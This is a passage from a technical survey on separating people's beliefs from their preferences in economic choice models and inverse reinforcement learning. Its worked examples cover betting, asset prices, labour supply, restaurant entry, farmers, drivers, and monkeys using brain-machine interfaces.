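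They also concede that their "misperception" may be a preference. A bettor who knows that a horse has a one in 54 chance of winning, but weights that chance as if it were one in 40, makes the same bets as someone who believes it is one in 40. Like the deductible choices, the exotic bets show only that the distortion acts on probabilities more than on money, not whether it is a mistake or a preference.

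Another weakness is that both models treat all bettors alike. Chiappori, Salanié and colleagues (2019), in *From Aggregate Betting Data to Individual Risk Preferences*, let bettors differ and found, again in American races, that expected utility fits very poorly and that nonlinear weighting of probabilities is crucial. Researchers have interpreted an older study of British races, by Bruno Jullien and Bernard Salanié, differently. Snowberg and Wolfers cite it as favouring explanations based on perception, while Barseghyan and colleagues list it among the studies that found little evidence of probability weighting.

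### Beliefs in asset prices

Financial markets put a price on risk every day, and investors' beliefs are part of that price. Suppose a security pays one dollar if there is a slump. It may be expensive because investors think a slump likely, or because a dollar is worth more to them when times are bad. The economist Stephen Ross proved that an observer can tell these apart under certain conditions. Let *Q*(*i*,*j*) be the price, when the economy is in state *i*, of a dollar payable if state *j* comes next. Ross's conditions amount to

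$$Q(i,j)=\delta\,\frac{m_j}{m_i}\,P(i,j)$$

where *P*(*i*,*j*) is the probability of moving from *i* to *j*, *m* is the value of an extra dollar in each state, and δ discounts the future. With two states there are four prices. There are also four unknowns: one probability for each starting state, the ratio of the two *m*s, and δ. The numbers match for any number of states, and a theorem about matrices of positive numbers guarantees a single solution.

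Suppose that booms and slumps are equally likely, a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much in a slump, and δ is 0.8. In a boom, a security that pays a dollar if a boom comes next costs 40 cents, and one that pays a dollar if a slump comes next costs 60. In a slump, the same two securities cost about 27 and 40 cents, because investors are already short of money. Each security therefore costs 1.5 times as much in a boom as in a slump. Ross's method uses this ratio to calculate how much more a dollar is worth in a slump, and it returns the correct probabilities of one half.

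Now suppose that each slump makes people permanently poorer, and that the next one would cut their income by the same proportion again. Investors then care about whether things get better or worse from here, whatever the current state. A dollar to be paid in a boom costs 40 cents and a dollar to be paid in a slump costs 60 cents, whether the economy is now in a boom or a slump. The only solution to Ross's equation is that a dollar is worth the same in both states, δ is 1, and the chance of a slump is 60 per cent. The equation therefore misidentifies investors who have correct beliefs and fear slumps as pessimists who don't mind risk.

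Jaroslav Borovička, Lars Hansen and José Scheinkman proved the general result in *Misspecified Recovery*. When some shocks permanently affect how investors value money, the probabilities that Ross's method returns include the investors' compensation for long-term risk. Many standard models of asset prices include such shocks. Borovička and his co-authors argue from evidence on actual prices that the recovered probabilities would be far from the true ones, and that an analyst who took them as true could badly misjudge how averse to risk investors are. They still consider the recovered probabilities useful for describing how markets price risk over long horizons.

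## What changes when long-run decision models allow wrong beliefs?

Economists usually estimate a dynamic discrete choice model in two steps, as in the bus study. They first estimate the dynamics by counting transitions, then treat the result as the chooser's beliefs when they estimate her rewards. They can split the work this way because the log-likelihood of the data is the sum of two parts:

$$\log L=\sum\log\pi(a|s;\,r,q)+\sum\log p(s'|s,a)$$

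The first part measures how well the rewards *r* and the beliefs *q* explain what people did, and the second measures how well the dynamics *p* explain what happened next. Counting the observed transitions gives the right *p* whatever people believed. The economist assumes rational expectations only when setting *q* equal to *p* in the first part.

An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, leave *q* free and estimate it together with *r*. One policy can't determine both, so they need extra restrictions, which depend on whether the decision has a deadline.

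### Decisions with a deadline

Suppose a woman decides each year whether to work, and will retire after the year she is 60. Her household's income is either low or high, and staying at home has a reward of zero. At 60 she has no later working years to consider, so her choice depends only on that year's reward for working. If she works half the time when income is low and 95 per cent of the time when it is high, then with σ equal to 1 the reward for working is 0 at low income and 3 at high income. By the soft value formula, starting that year is worth 0.69 with a low income and 3.05 with a high one, a difference of 2.36.

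At 59, on a low income, she works 72 per cent of the time, so working is worth 0.94 more to her than staying at home. The reward for working is still 0, so the 0.94 must come from the effect she expects work to have on next year's income. If we ignore discounting, she thinks that working raises her chance of a high income by 0.94/2.36, or 40 percentage points. If the true figure is 10 points, an economist who assumes she knows it will expect her to work only 56 per cent of the time, and will have to distort the reward for working to get closer to 72 per cent.

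An and colleagues prove that this reasoning extends to any number of states and actions, as long as rewards and beliefs stay the same from year to year and the economist knows the discount factor and the distribution of the random shocks. The data can even stop before the final year. The economist then compares one year's choices with the next year's, which cancels out the rewards and leaves only the change in the value of the future as the deadline approaches. With *J* states, the method needs 2*J* consecutive years of choices, or 2*J* − 2 if they include the final year.

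The method assumes that rewards don't change with age, and it can give the wrong answer if they do. If the woman enjoys working 0.7 less at 60 than at 59, only 0.24 of the 0.94 comes from her expectations, and her belief about work and income is correct. An economist using the method would infer a false belief when only her taste had changed. With more years of data than the method needs, the economist can check whether one set of rewards and beliefs fits every year, but a bad fit wouldn't show whether the rewards or the beliefs had changed.

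Another restriction cannot be tested with choices. The economist has to supply the woman's beliefs for at least one combination of state and action, usually by assuming that they are correct there. Her behaviour at 59 reveals only how much difference she thinks work makes to her chance of a high income, so she may put that chance at 50 per cent with work and 10 per cent without, or at 90 and 50. Further years of choices show how her expectations vary with her present income, but not their overall level. An and colleagues acknowledge that other values for the supplied beliefs would satisfy the model's equations just as well.

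### Decisions without a deadline

A model of a bus fleet superintendent's decisions may have no final month. His policy then never changes, so researchers can't learn anything by comparing it over time. In this case, An and colleagues need a second state variable about which the chooser has correct beliefs. It must move independently of the first, and each step in it must change the reward by the same amount. They suggest that an economy-wide variable might qualify, because people may understand it better than their own circumstances.

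For the superintendent, the variable could be the price of fuel. If each ten-cent rise adds the same amount to the cost of running an old engine, the reward changes linearly with price. Any bend in the relation between price and the log-odds of replacing an engine must then come from his view of the future, including what he expects to happen to mileage. The economist can work out those expectations by measuring the bend at several prices, but must also know the superintendent's beliefs about one action in every state. It seems safe to assume his beliefs about replacing an engine are known, because replacement resets the mileage to zero.

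The method assumes that fuel prices affect costs in a straight line. If the effect is curved, the economist will mistake the curve for evidence about beliefs. The economist can test whether the bends vary enough for the calculation to work and, with more prices than the method requires, can partly test the straight-line assumption. But the economist can't use the superintendent's choices to confirm that he understands fuel prices, because interpreting those choices with this method already requires assuming that he does.

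An and colleagues simulated people with false beliefs and true rewards of −2, 0.4 and 2.1 in three states. The two-step method estimated these rewards as about −2.5, 0.2 and 2.6, and its estimates were no closer with 2,500 people than with 300. The new method estimated the rewards almost exactly but the beliefs much less precisely, with standard errors as large as 0.39 for some probabilities even with 2,500 people. In a simulation without a deadline, where beliefs were only moderately wrong, the two-step estimates were off by at most 0.03.

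### Women's decisions to work

An and colleagues applied the deadline method to 1,767 American women aged 39 to 60. The data came from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running household survey, and covered at least six years for each woman. They sorted household income into low (up to $17,000 a year), medium, and high (above $150,000), and assumed that high-income households correctly foresaw their income if the wife worked. The table compares the recovered beliefs, in per cent, with what happened when the wife stayed at home.

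| Income this year | Low next year: believed | Actual | Medium next year: believed | Actual | High next year: believed | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 39.4 | 74.7 | 35.5 | 25.0 | 25.2 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 24.3 | 6.9 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 20.1 | 1.1 |
| High | 45.0 | 0.7 | 30.5 | 23.7 | 24.5 | 75.6 |

An earlier version of An, Hu and Xiao (2021) concludes that poor households are too optimistic and rich ones too pessimistic. The journal version also finds that workers do not hold rational expectations about their income.

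These recovered beliefs are hard to take literally. Families earning over $150,000 would have to believe that they had a 45 per cent chance of dropping below $17,000 within a year if the wife stayed at home. Low-income households would have to believe that having the wife work raises their chance of still having a low income next year from 39 to 57 per cent.

The model's convention of setting the reward for staying at home to zero at every income may be partly responsible. It means that a household with the wife at home is no better off on $150,000 than on $17,000. By the soft value formula, starting the final year with a medium income instead of a low one is therefore worth only about 0.37. Expected income then has little influence on choices, and beliefs have to be very wrong to explain even small changes in choices. In the fitted model, the share of low-income women who work is 45.9 per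 cent at 55 and 47.6 per cent at 60. A slight change in taste with age could easily account for a difference that small. So could differences between women, because the application assumes that they all share the same beliefs. The theory does allow for a few hidden types if there are enough years of data.

The recovered rewards differ little between free beliefs and rational expectations. With free beliefs, the reward for working is −0.10, 0.57 and 0.44 for women with low, medium and high incomes. With rational expectations, it is −0.16, 0.50 and 0.63. None of these differences is much larger than its standard error. Correct beliefs would also change the women's behaviour only modestly. At 55, the share who work would rise by about 1.6 percentage points among those with low incomes and 1.5 among those with medium incomes, and fall by 3.8 among those with high incomes. An and colleagues suggest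 on this basis that telling poorer women how incomes really change could bring more of them into work. The case for such a policy is weak, because the predicted effect is small and the beliefs behind it are in doubt.

### What rivals expect of each other

A firm that plans ahead also has to predict what its competitors will do. *Identification and estimation of dynamic games when players' beliefs are not in equilibrium* (Aguirregabiria and Magesan, 2012) allows firms to predict each other wrongly. The published application is to where McDonald's and Burger King chose to open restaurants in the early years of British fast food.

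Their method starts from an exclusion restriction, the assumption that the restaurants McDonald's had last year don't directly affect Burger King's profit this year. Those restaurants do affect what McDonald's does next, because it has already paid to open them and finds it cheaper to open new ones nearby. So if Burger King responds to last year's McDonald's network, it must be because the network changes Burger King's prediction of where McDonald's will be this year.

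Suppose a new Burger King is worth 2 in a town without a McDonald's that year and −1 in a town with one, so competition lowers its value by 3. The chance of facing a McDonald's is 80 per cent in towns close to last year's network, 50 per cent in towns at a medium distance and 20 per cent in remote towns. Burger King is right about the first two but believes the chance in remote towns is 40 per cent. It therefore values an opening at −0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 in the three kinds of town, and opens in 40, 62 and 69 per cent of them, respectively.

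An observer who assumes correct beliefs expects these values to fall in a straight line as the true chance of facing a McDonald's rises. Between middling and close towns, the chance rises by 30 points and the value falls by 0.9. Between remote and middling towns, the chance also rises by 30 points, but the value falls by only 0.3. The values don't lie on a line, so the observer can reject the assumption without knowing anything about profits. In general, if ℓ is the log-odds of opening, *B* is Burger King's belief and *z* is the rival's past network, then in this one-period version

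$$\frac{\ell(z_3)-\ell(z_1)}{\ell(z_2)-\ell(z_1)}=\frac{B(z_3)-B(z_1)}{B(z_2)-B(z_1)}$$

The profits cancel out. The left side comes from Burger King's behaviour, and if Burger King's beliefs are correct, the right side comes from McDonald's behaviour.

An observer who assumes Burger King's beliefs are correct and fits the best line anyway will estimate that competition costs Burger King about 2 instead of 3. Burger King looks less averse to competing with McDonald's than it is because it underestimates how safe the remote towns are from competition.

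The test misses some mistakes. If Burger King put the three chances at 60, 50 and 40 per cent, its values would be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which lie on a line, so it would pass the test and competition would seem to cost it only 1. A failure also doesn't prove that beliefs are wrong, because the exclusion restriction may be false instead. For example, an old McDonald's might have won loyal customers who will never try a rival.

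Aguirregabiria and Magesan need to know the chains' beliefs in some markets to recover them in others. They assume that each chain predicts the other correctly in markets close to the other's existing restaurants, and leave its beliefs about more distant markets free. In the example, the observer can then use the close and middling towns to work out that an opening is worth 2 without competition and that competition lowers that value by 3. A value of 0.8 in remote towns means that Burger King puts the chance of a McDonald's there at (2 − 0.8)/3, or 40 per cent. The observer could instead ask managers what they expected in a few markets, which would replace the untestable assumption with answers that can be checked.

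In the British data, Burger King was much less likely to open a restaurant where it already had several, but the number of McDonald's restaurants there made almost no difference. McDonald's, however, did respond to Burger King. It is hard to explain why only one chain reacts using a standard equilibrium model, in which the two compete for the same customers and predict each other correctly. Aguirregabiria and Magesan found significant evidence of biased beliefs. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* reports that Burger King's beliefs were the biased ones, and that assuming they were unbiased made the estimated effect of competition smaller.

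Laboratory games, where the experimenter sets the money payoffs, have given mixed results. Aguirregabiria tested for unbiased beliefs in two sets of earlier experiments. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't, a player seemed to predict the opponent correctly. In a game about contributing to a public good, the test rejected unbiased beliefs when refusing to cooperate paid relatively little.

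### Known payoffs and changing beliefs

In Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong's 2025 study of tennis serves, the only payoff is winning the service game. The score is the state, and it determines how much each point matters. A server who wins 60 per cent of points will win the game from deuce 69 per cent of the time. Winning the next point raises that to 88 per cent and losing it lowers it to 42 per cent, so the point is worth 0.46 of a game. A server who thinks aiming wide adds five percentage points to the chance of winning the point must therefore value aiming wide at about 0.023 of a game.

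In equilibrium, every serve direction a player uses should give the same chance of winning the game. Anderson and colleagues rejected this for professional players, and calculated that most elite servers could win significantly more often by choosing their directions differently. Even in sport, though, fixing the payoff can lead to wrong conclusions about beliefs. If a server avoids a tiring serve to save energy for the next set, an analyst whose model counts only games won will interpret this as a mistaken belief about where to aim.

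Tennis players also learn during a match, and the women in the household survey had up to 22 years to learn about their incomes. An and colleagues' method assumes that beliefs stay fixed. *Firms' Beliefs and Learning* (Aguirregabiria and Jeon, 2018) describes models that specify how beliefs change. In a Bayesian version, a firm starts with several candidate accounts of the dynamics and gives more weight to those that predicted events well. If one of the candidates is true, the firm's beliefs approach the truth under mild conditions.

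In adaptive learning, the new belief is a weighted average of the old one and the latest observation. If the latest observation always has a weight of 0.1, a firm that correctly gives an event a probability of 0.3 will raise it to 0.37 when the event happens. The firm's belief never settles on the true probability, but it may adjust faster than under Bayesian learning when that probability changes. An observer who assumes either rule has far fewer beliefs to estimate, but must know the rule and the firm's initial belief.

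Laboratory evidence suggests that no single rule fits everyone. In 2025, Tianshi Mu and co-authors reanalysed experiments in which subjects saw a few balls drawn from one of two containers and guessed which container it was. Bayes' rule adds the logarithm of the starting odds to a term for the strength of the evidence, weighting the two equally. It was the best single description of their guesses, but a significant share of subjects gave too much weight to either the sample or the starting odds.

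Suppose the starting odds are 2 to 1 against the first container and the sample favours that container by 3 to 1. Bayes' rule gives it a probability of 60 per cent. Someone who counts the evidence double puts the probability at 82 per cent, and someone who counts the evidence half puts it at 46 per cent and guesses the other container. But a subject who doubled the weight on both the starting odds and the evidence would always favour the same container as Bayes' rule, so only the amount of noise in that subject's guesses could reveal the overconfidence.

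### Newer results

A wrong prior can also look like a preference when people choose how much to find out. In the model that Kristensen and Zhu study, the probability of choosing option *j* is

$$P_j=\frac{P^0_j\exp(v_j/\lambda)}{\sum_k P^0_k\exp(v_k/\lambda)}$$

where *v* is what each option is really worth, λ is the cost of information, and *P*⁰ is how often the chooser would expect to pick each option, given her prior. This is the softmax formula with an extra weight for each option. If her prior leads her to expect to pick the first of two options 80 per cent of the time, she favours it as though it were worth 1.39λ more than it is. An observer who leaves out the prior will call this a taste for the first option. The effect grows with the cost of information, and it disappears when information is free. If her prior gives an option a weight of zero, she never chooses it, however good it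 is, and her choices reveal almost nothing about its value.

Kristensen and Zhu's results cover single choices, whereas An and colleagues' cover sequences. Both get exact answers by adding restrictions. Chen and co-authors, whose 2024 work Kristensen and Zhu discuss, accept a range of answers instead. They let people's probabilities differ from the true ones by up to a chosen statistical distance and calculate every conclusion that remains possible. Setting the distance to zero is the same as assuming rational expectations, and a larger distance gives a wider range. Economists using this method have to choose the maximum distance, but they no longer have to specify the situations in which people's beliefs are correct.

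## How sensitive is inverse reinforcement learning to the dynamics it assumes?

Skalse and Abate show that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed dynamics can by itself cause a large error in the reward that inverse reinforcement learning infers, under most standard models. By contrast, economists who set a limit on how wrong people's beliefs can be hope that slightly wrong beliefs will cause only slightly wrong estimates. How worrying the result is depends on how Skalse and Abate measure the error in the reward.

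### When a recovered reward counts as close

Skalse and Abate treat a model of behaviour as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The observer assumes the function *f*, but the chooser follows another function, *g*. An observer who sees the policy *g*(*R*) looks for a reward *R̂* with *f*(*R̂*) = *g*(*R*). The model *f* is ε-robust to *g* if every such *R̂* lies within a distance ε of the true *R*. The definition also requires that the error would stay within ε if *f* were correct, that *f* can produce every policy that *g* can, and that *f* and *g* differ.

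Comparing two reward functions number by number doesn't show how much the preferences they represent differ. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the numbers a great deal but leaves the chooser's preferences the same. If the rewards are all very small, reversing their signs hardly changes the numbers but reverses every preference. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had avoided distances by testing only whether two rewards were equivalent, for example by ranking all policies in the same order, which doesn't distinguish a slight error from a disastrous one.

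Their later paper compares two rewards using a distance called STARC. It first replaces each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only in ways that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as reward shaping or moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's average the same. It then rescales both replacements to a length of 1 and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. The worst loss from following a wrong reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible results, always lies between two fixed multiples of its STARC distance from the true reward.

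### Two farmers with the same record

The theorem covers any model in which behaviour stays the same when reward is moved between an action's outcomes without changing the average. Softmax choice, maximum-entropy IRL and perfect optimisation all qualify. If the observer's dynamics differ even slightly from the chooser's, for even one action in one state, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5.

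Suppose two farmers each decide every year whether to plant a field or leave it fallow, and leaving it fallow is worth 0. One farmer's crop thrives in a wet spring and the other's in a dry one. Both think the probability of a wet spring is 50 per cent, but it is actually 51 per cent.

| | Reward if wet | Reward if dry | Value of planting at 50% | Value of planting at 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First farmer | 101 | −99 | 1 | 3 |
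| Second farmer | −99 | 101 | 1 | −1 |

Both farmers value planting at 1, so with σ equal to 1 they plant in 73 per cent of years. An observer who knows the true odds, and assumes that the farmers do too, infers that planting is worth 1 to each of them. This estimate has the wrong sign for the second farmer, so a machine that planted for him would lose him an average of one unit a year.

The 0.5 in the theorem comes from pairs like this one. At the true odds, the farmers' rewards rank planting and fallow in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1. Their records are identical, so the observer must give the same answer for both, and any answer is at least 0.5 from one of them. Measuring the distance at the odds the farmers believe in doesn't help either. The farmers' rewards then agree, but the observer's model can't distinguish between rewards that have the same average at 51 per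 cent and different averages at 50.

A smaller error in the odds can have the same effect if the harvests are larger. If the true probability were 50.1 per cent, for example, rewards of 1,001 and −999 would be enough. Because the theorem sets no limit on the rewards, any error, however small, can have this effect.

Larger errors in the assumed dynamics can mislead an observer even without extreme rewards. Skalse and Abate describe a grid on which someone believes that her moves are slippery, so that stepping right takes her right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose she gets −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal, which averages 1. She will step right as eagerly as someone who gets 1 for all three. An observer who assumes that moves go exactly where they are aimed can't tell these two people apart, though the first would avoid stepping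 right if she believed that too.

Using the wrong discount factor has the same effect as using the wrong dynamics, again no matter how small the error. But a wrong value for the noise, σ, doesn't change the ranking of policies, because it only rescales the recovered reward.

### Ruling out rewards in advance

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the theorem might not apply if the observer rules out some rewards beforehand without excluding the true one. An observer who knows that the second farmer's crop grows best in dry weather can discard the first farmer's reward. But the observer's assumed probability is still wrong, and the observer still has to find a reward among those left that fits the farmer's choices.

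Some common restrictions on the reward don't help. For example, many IRL methods let the reward depend only on the chooser's current state. But a wet spring with a crop in the ground is a state, so both farmers' rewards satisfy that restriction.

Limiting the size of the rewards reduces the harm from a wrong probability. The error in the value of planting is the error in the probability times the difference between the two harvests, here 0.01 × 200, or 2. If no farmer could gain or lose more than 10 units, the error would be at most 0.2. The observer could then get the sign of the value wrong only for farmers who were nearly indifferent, and they would lose at most 0.2 units a year by following the bad advice. The STARC distance would still be 1 whenever the sign was wrong, because it measures a farmer's loss as a share of what is at stake in his decision, however small that is.

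### How much do worst cases matter?

The guarantee fails if a single pair of rewards violates it, even if the observer would do well with nearly all others. By the same standard, IRL isn't robust to small errors in the observed policy either. A faint preference and its opposite produce almost the same behaviour, so an observer with correct dynamics and a long but finite record can confuse them. The lack of a guarantee is therefore little evidence of how often IRL goes wrong.

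Skalse and Abate suggest a less demanding version. If the observer can specify a set of rewards that contains the true one with 95 per cent probability, the method returns a reward from that set whenever one fits, and the model is ε-robust within the set, then the recovered reward will be within ε of the truth at least 95 per cent of the time. Someone would still have to find such a set and show that the model is robust on it.

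Other work is more encouraging. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* gives conditions under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Skalse and Abate object that one of these conditions, strong log-concavity, is opaque, and that nobody has shown whether it usually holds. Chan and colleagues (2021), whom Skalse and Abate cite, ran experiments with many models from behavioural psychology. They confirmed that a wrong model can cause large errors, but found that the errors shrank as the model improved.

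The most relevant guarantee comes from *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), which lets the observer choose the dynamics under which an expert demonstrates a task. The guarantee requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, with a limit on the size of the weights. After a warm-up period, the loss from using the recovered reward under any of the available dynamics falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. If new dynamics depend on parts of the reward that none of the available dynamics revealed, there is a further loss that more demonstrations can't reduce.

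In one of their simulations, with ten quite different sets of dynamics and 100 demonstrations, the worst loss over 1,000 unseen sets was about 0.03. IRL trained on only one set had a worst loss of 0.18, higher than the 0.15 from copying the expert's policy.

The method relies on these experts always knowing which dynamics they face. In tests on mazes, it often selects a maze whose goals are all blocked for the expert to demonstrate in. The expert wanders at random there, which shows that no other square is worth more than the rest. An expert who didn't know that the goals were blocked would head for the best one, and the observer would conclude that the squares along the way were attractive.

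Villin and colleagues state that their guarantees still hold for experts who fall short of the best policy, with an additional error proportional to the shortfall. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem because a tiny mistake about probabilities can cause a large shortfall. The second farmer is wrong by one percentage point, but if he knew the true odds he would plant in 27 per cent of years instead of 73, and would be 0.46 units a year better off. An observer who wants to know whether false beliefs will spoil the recovered reward should therefore ask how much worse off those beliefs leave the chooser, as well as how far they are from the truth.

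### Why model-free methods make the same assumption

Model-free IRL methods never write down the dynamics, but they still assume rational expectations, because they learn from recorded transitions. They borrow their approach from Q-learning, a method from 1989 by which a program learns the value of actions through trial and error. After each step, the program adjusts its estimate for the action it took:

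$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r(s,a)+\beta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here α is a small step size and *s′* is the state that actually followed. The formula contains no probabilities because, as Rawat and Rust explain, the environment "draws" the next state. Over many steps the draws average out, so the program learns what each action is worth under the environment's own probabilities.

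A program learning to act well needs this averaging. Model-free IRL applies it to someone else's decisions. It infers from a person's choices how much each action is worth to them, subtracts the average value of the states that followed in the records, and treats the remainder as the reward.

The driver's choices, for example, imply that he values the icy shortcut at 6. If he got through on 90 of 100 recorded trips, the outcomes average 9, so the method infers a reward of −3 for ice, as the rational-expectations observer did.

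To get the right answer from these records, the observer would have to count each success as two thirds of a trip and each failure as four trips, which turns 90 successes and 10 failures into 60 and 40. But those weights depend on the driver's belief that he has a 0.6 chance of success, which the records don't contain. An observer with an explicit model can at least try other dynamics and see how much the inferred reward changes. A model-free method has no transition function to replace, so the assumption is easy to forget. If the transitions come from a simulator, the method attributes the simulator's probabilities to the chooser instead.

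### Drivers who don't notice ice

A driver who fails to notice a patch of ice plans as if the road were dry. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulated such drivers on a small grid. Drivers gain 100 points for reaching the goal. They lose 1 or 2 points for each move, 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. Ice carries no penalty, but a car on it slips sideways with probability 0.4.

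At the start of a trip, each simulated driver selects some of the objects on the road and then drives optimally as if the others weren't there. A selection is more likely if it leads to a good plan and contains few objects. It also depends on personal biases, in this case towards noticing cones and against noticing ice. A driver who leaves out a patch of ice in effect believes the chance of slipping there is 0 instead of 0.4.

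Banerjee and colleagues generated 100 trips in one layout and applied a standard IRL method that assumed the drivers knew about the ice. They supplied the true rewards for the goal, the cones and the cars. To explain why drivers crossed the ice, the method could add a bonus for any icy patch and another for an icy patch between cones. It could also adjust the discount factor and two kinds of random error.

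The method couldn't reproduce the drivers' behaviour. The drivers used two icy patches between cones about equally often, but the fitted policy used the first and largely avoided the second. It was also much more erratic than the drivers and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Its likelihood was substantially worse than that of a model that allowed for inattention.

A likely reason is that a planner who knows about slipping has to weigh the bonus against what the car might slide into, which differs between the two patches. A driver who hasn't seen the ice doesn't consider this risk. The method could have matched the drivers' average behaviour with a separate reward for every action in every square, as the theorem by Cao and colleagues guarantees. It still would not have captured the fact that a driver who overlooks an object overlooks it for the whole trip.

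The study shows that a reward for ice can fail to account for behavior caused by a false belief, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Banerjee and colleagues chose the layout to demonstrate the problem. The data came from the inattentive model rather than from human drivers, so that model was bound to fit best.

They also tested whether their method could recover the biases. With 1,000 simulated drivers and 125 trips each, it estimated the biases about ice and cones well, but was less accurate for the bias about parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that even drivers inclined to ignore parked cars mostly pay attention to them, so the bias rarely shows in their driving. The method also worked for 215 simulated drivers in ten real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, using the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving from each driver. In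 all these tests the observer already knew the reward and inferred only what the drivers had noticed.

### Predicting an agent whose beliefs are unknown

An observer who can't separate beliefs from rewards may still be able to predict what someone will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how well an observer can predict an AI system that maximises a utility the observer can measure. It assumes that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the conditions where the observer has watched it. The observer doesn't know the system's beliefs about why those effects occur, and these beliefs can affect what it does in new conditions.

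In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Among the 40 per cent of patients with a certain blood pressure, A always works and B works half the time. Doctors then start giving everyone a second drug that brings their blood pressure to that level. For the other 60 per cent of patients, there are no records of how either treatment works at the new level, so the system may believe anything about them. It may expect A to succeed in anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of all patients, and B in anywhere from 20 to 80. It could prefer A by up to 80 percentage points or B by up to 40, so the observer can't tell which it will choose.

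If 90 per cent of patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same success rates, the range would be 90 to 100 per cent for A and 45 to 55 for B. The observer could then be certain that the system would choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove that, for changes like this one, which set a variable to a known value, an observer can rule out a decision only if some alternative is sure to look better to the system. Watching the system in more environments narrows the ranges. If the system learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

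They also let the system be slightly wrong about the conditions it has already met, with its probabilities off by up to 0.1 in total. Randomly sampling possible beliefs within that limit widened the range only moderately, to a preference of up to 88 points for A or 55 for B. Utility in their model always lies between 0 and 1, so a small error in beliefs can't have the enormous effect it had for the farmers.

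Uncertainty about the goal also widens the range. Suppose the system pursues health by its own definition, and at least 90 per cent of the patients who are healthy by the measurement also meet that definition. The system could then prefer A by up to 82 points or B by up to 64. If the observer knows nothing about how the definition and the measurement are related, the system could prefer either treatment by up to 100 points, and the observer cannot use its past behaviour to predict its choice.

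## Can a person's internal dynamics model and reward be learned from behaviour?

Several algorithms estimate what the chooser believes about the dynamics instead of assuming it. This is easiest when the observer already knows the chooser's goal, as in the tennis study. One of the earliest algorithms handled such a case.

### Monkeys moving a cursor

Golub, Chase and Yu (2013), in *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, studied a monkey using a brain-machine interface, which converts neural activity into cursor movement. The researchers had set the rule for this conversion and knew which target the monkey was trying to hit, but not what movement the monkey expected its brain activity to cause.

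Two years later, Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, applied the idea to two rhesus monkeys. The real rule was

$$x_t=Ax_{t-1}+Bu_t+b$$

where *x* is the cursor's position and velocity, *u* is the activity of the recorded neurons, and the researchers chose *A*, *B* and *b*. They assumed that each monkey expected a rule of the same form but with its own values, *Â*, *B̂* and *b̂*.

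Visual information took about 100 milliseconds to reach one monkey's motor cortex and 133 milliseconds to reach the other's, so each monkey had to act on a prediction of where the cursor was. The method assumes that the monkey made this prediction with its internal model and then aimed straight at the target from the predicted position. The 2013 algorithm alternates between estimating where the monkey thought the cursor was, given the current guess at the internal model, and refitting the internal model to those estimates.

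Both monkeys hit nearly every target, taking less than a second on average. When the cursor went off course, the monkey's aim would often have been correct if the cursor had moved as it expected. On trials they had left out of the estimation, the researchers passed the same brain activity through the estimated internal model instead of the real rule that moved the cursor. This removed 70 per cent of the aiming error for one monkey and 59 per cent for the other.

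They needed the neural recordings to discover this. When they fitted the internal model to the cursor's movements alone, it explained almost none of the error. Many patterns of brain activity move the cursor in the same way under the real rule. The monkey may expect those patterns to have different effects, but the cursor's path doesn't show which one occurred. Most of the observers in this report likewise have only behaviour to work from, without neural recordings.

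Reviewers asked Golub and colleagues whether the fitted model was really a belief, since the monkeys might have known the rule but found some of the brain activity it required hard to produce. The researchers showed that the monkeys had moved the cursor in every direction. They also simulated monkeys with correct beliefs and realistic neural noise. The real rule explained the simulated activity better than the fitted model did, whereas the reverse was true for the real monkeys. This makes a false belief the more likely explanation, although the monkeys may still have found some directions harder than others. The fitted model also changed when the researchers altered the rule, as we would expect if it captured a belief.

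### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

If the observer doesn't know the goal either, there are three things to estimate: the reward, the internal dynamics model and the real dynamics. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, by Michael Herman and co-authors, gives each its own parameters. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of the data is

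$$\log L=\sum\left[\log\pi(a|s;\theta_r,\theta_q)+\log p(s'|s,a;\theta_p)\right]$$

where θ*ᵣ* contains the weights of the reward's features, θ*_q* describes the beliefs and θ*ₚ* describes the real dynamics. These are the same two parts into which economists split the likelihood. The method, known as SERD, adjusts all the parameters in small steps in whatever direction makes the data more likely. To do so, it needs to know how each parameter affects the chance of the observed action:

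$$\frac{\partial\log\pi(a|s)}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial\theta}-\sum_b\pi(b|s)\,\frac{\partial Q(s,b)}{\partial\theta}$$

A change makes an action more likely if it raises that action's value by more than it raises the average value of the available actions. For a parameter of the beliefs, the change in value is

$$\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial\theta_q}=\beta\sum_{s'}\frac{\partial q(s'|s,a)}{\partial\theta_q}V(s')+\beta\sum_{s'}q(s'|s,a)\sum_b\pi(b|s')\,\frac{\partial Q(s',b)}{\partial\theta_q}$$

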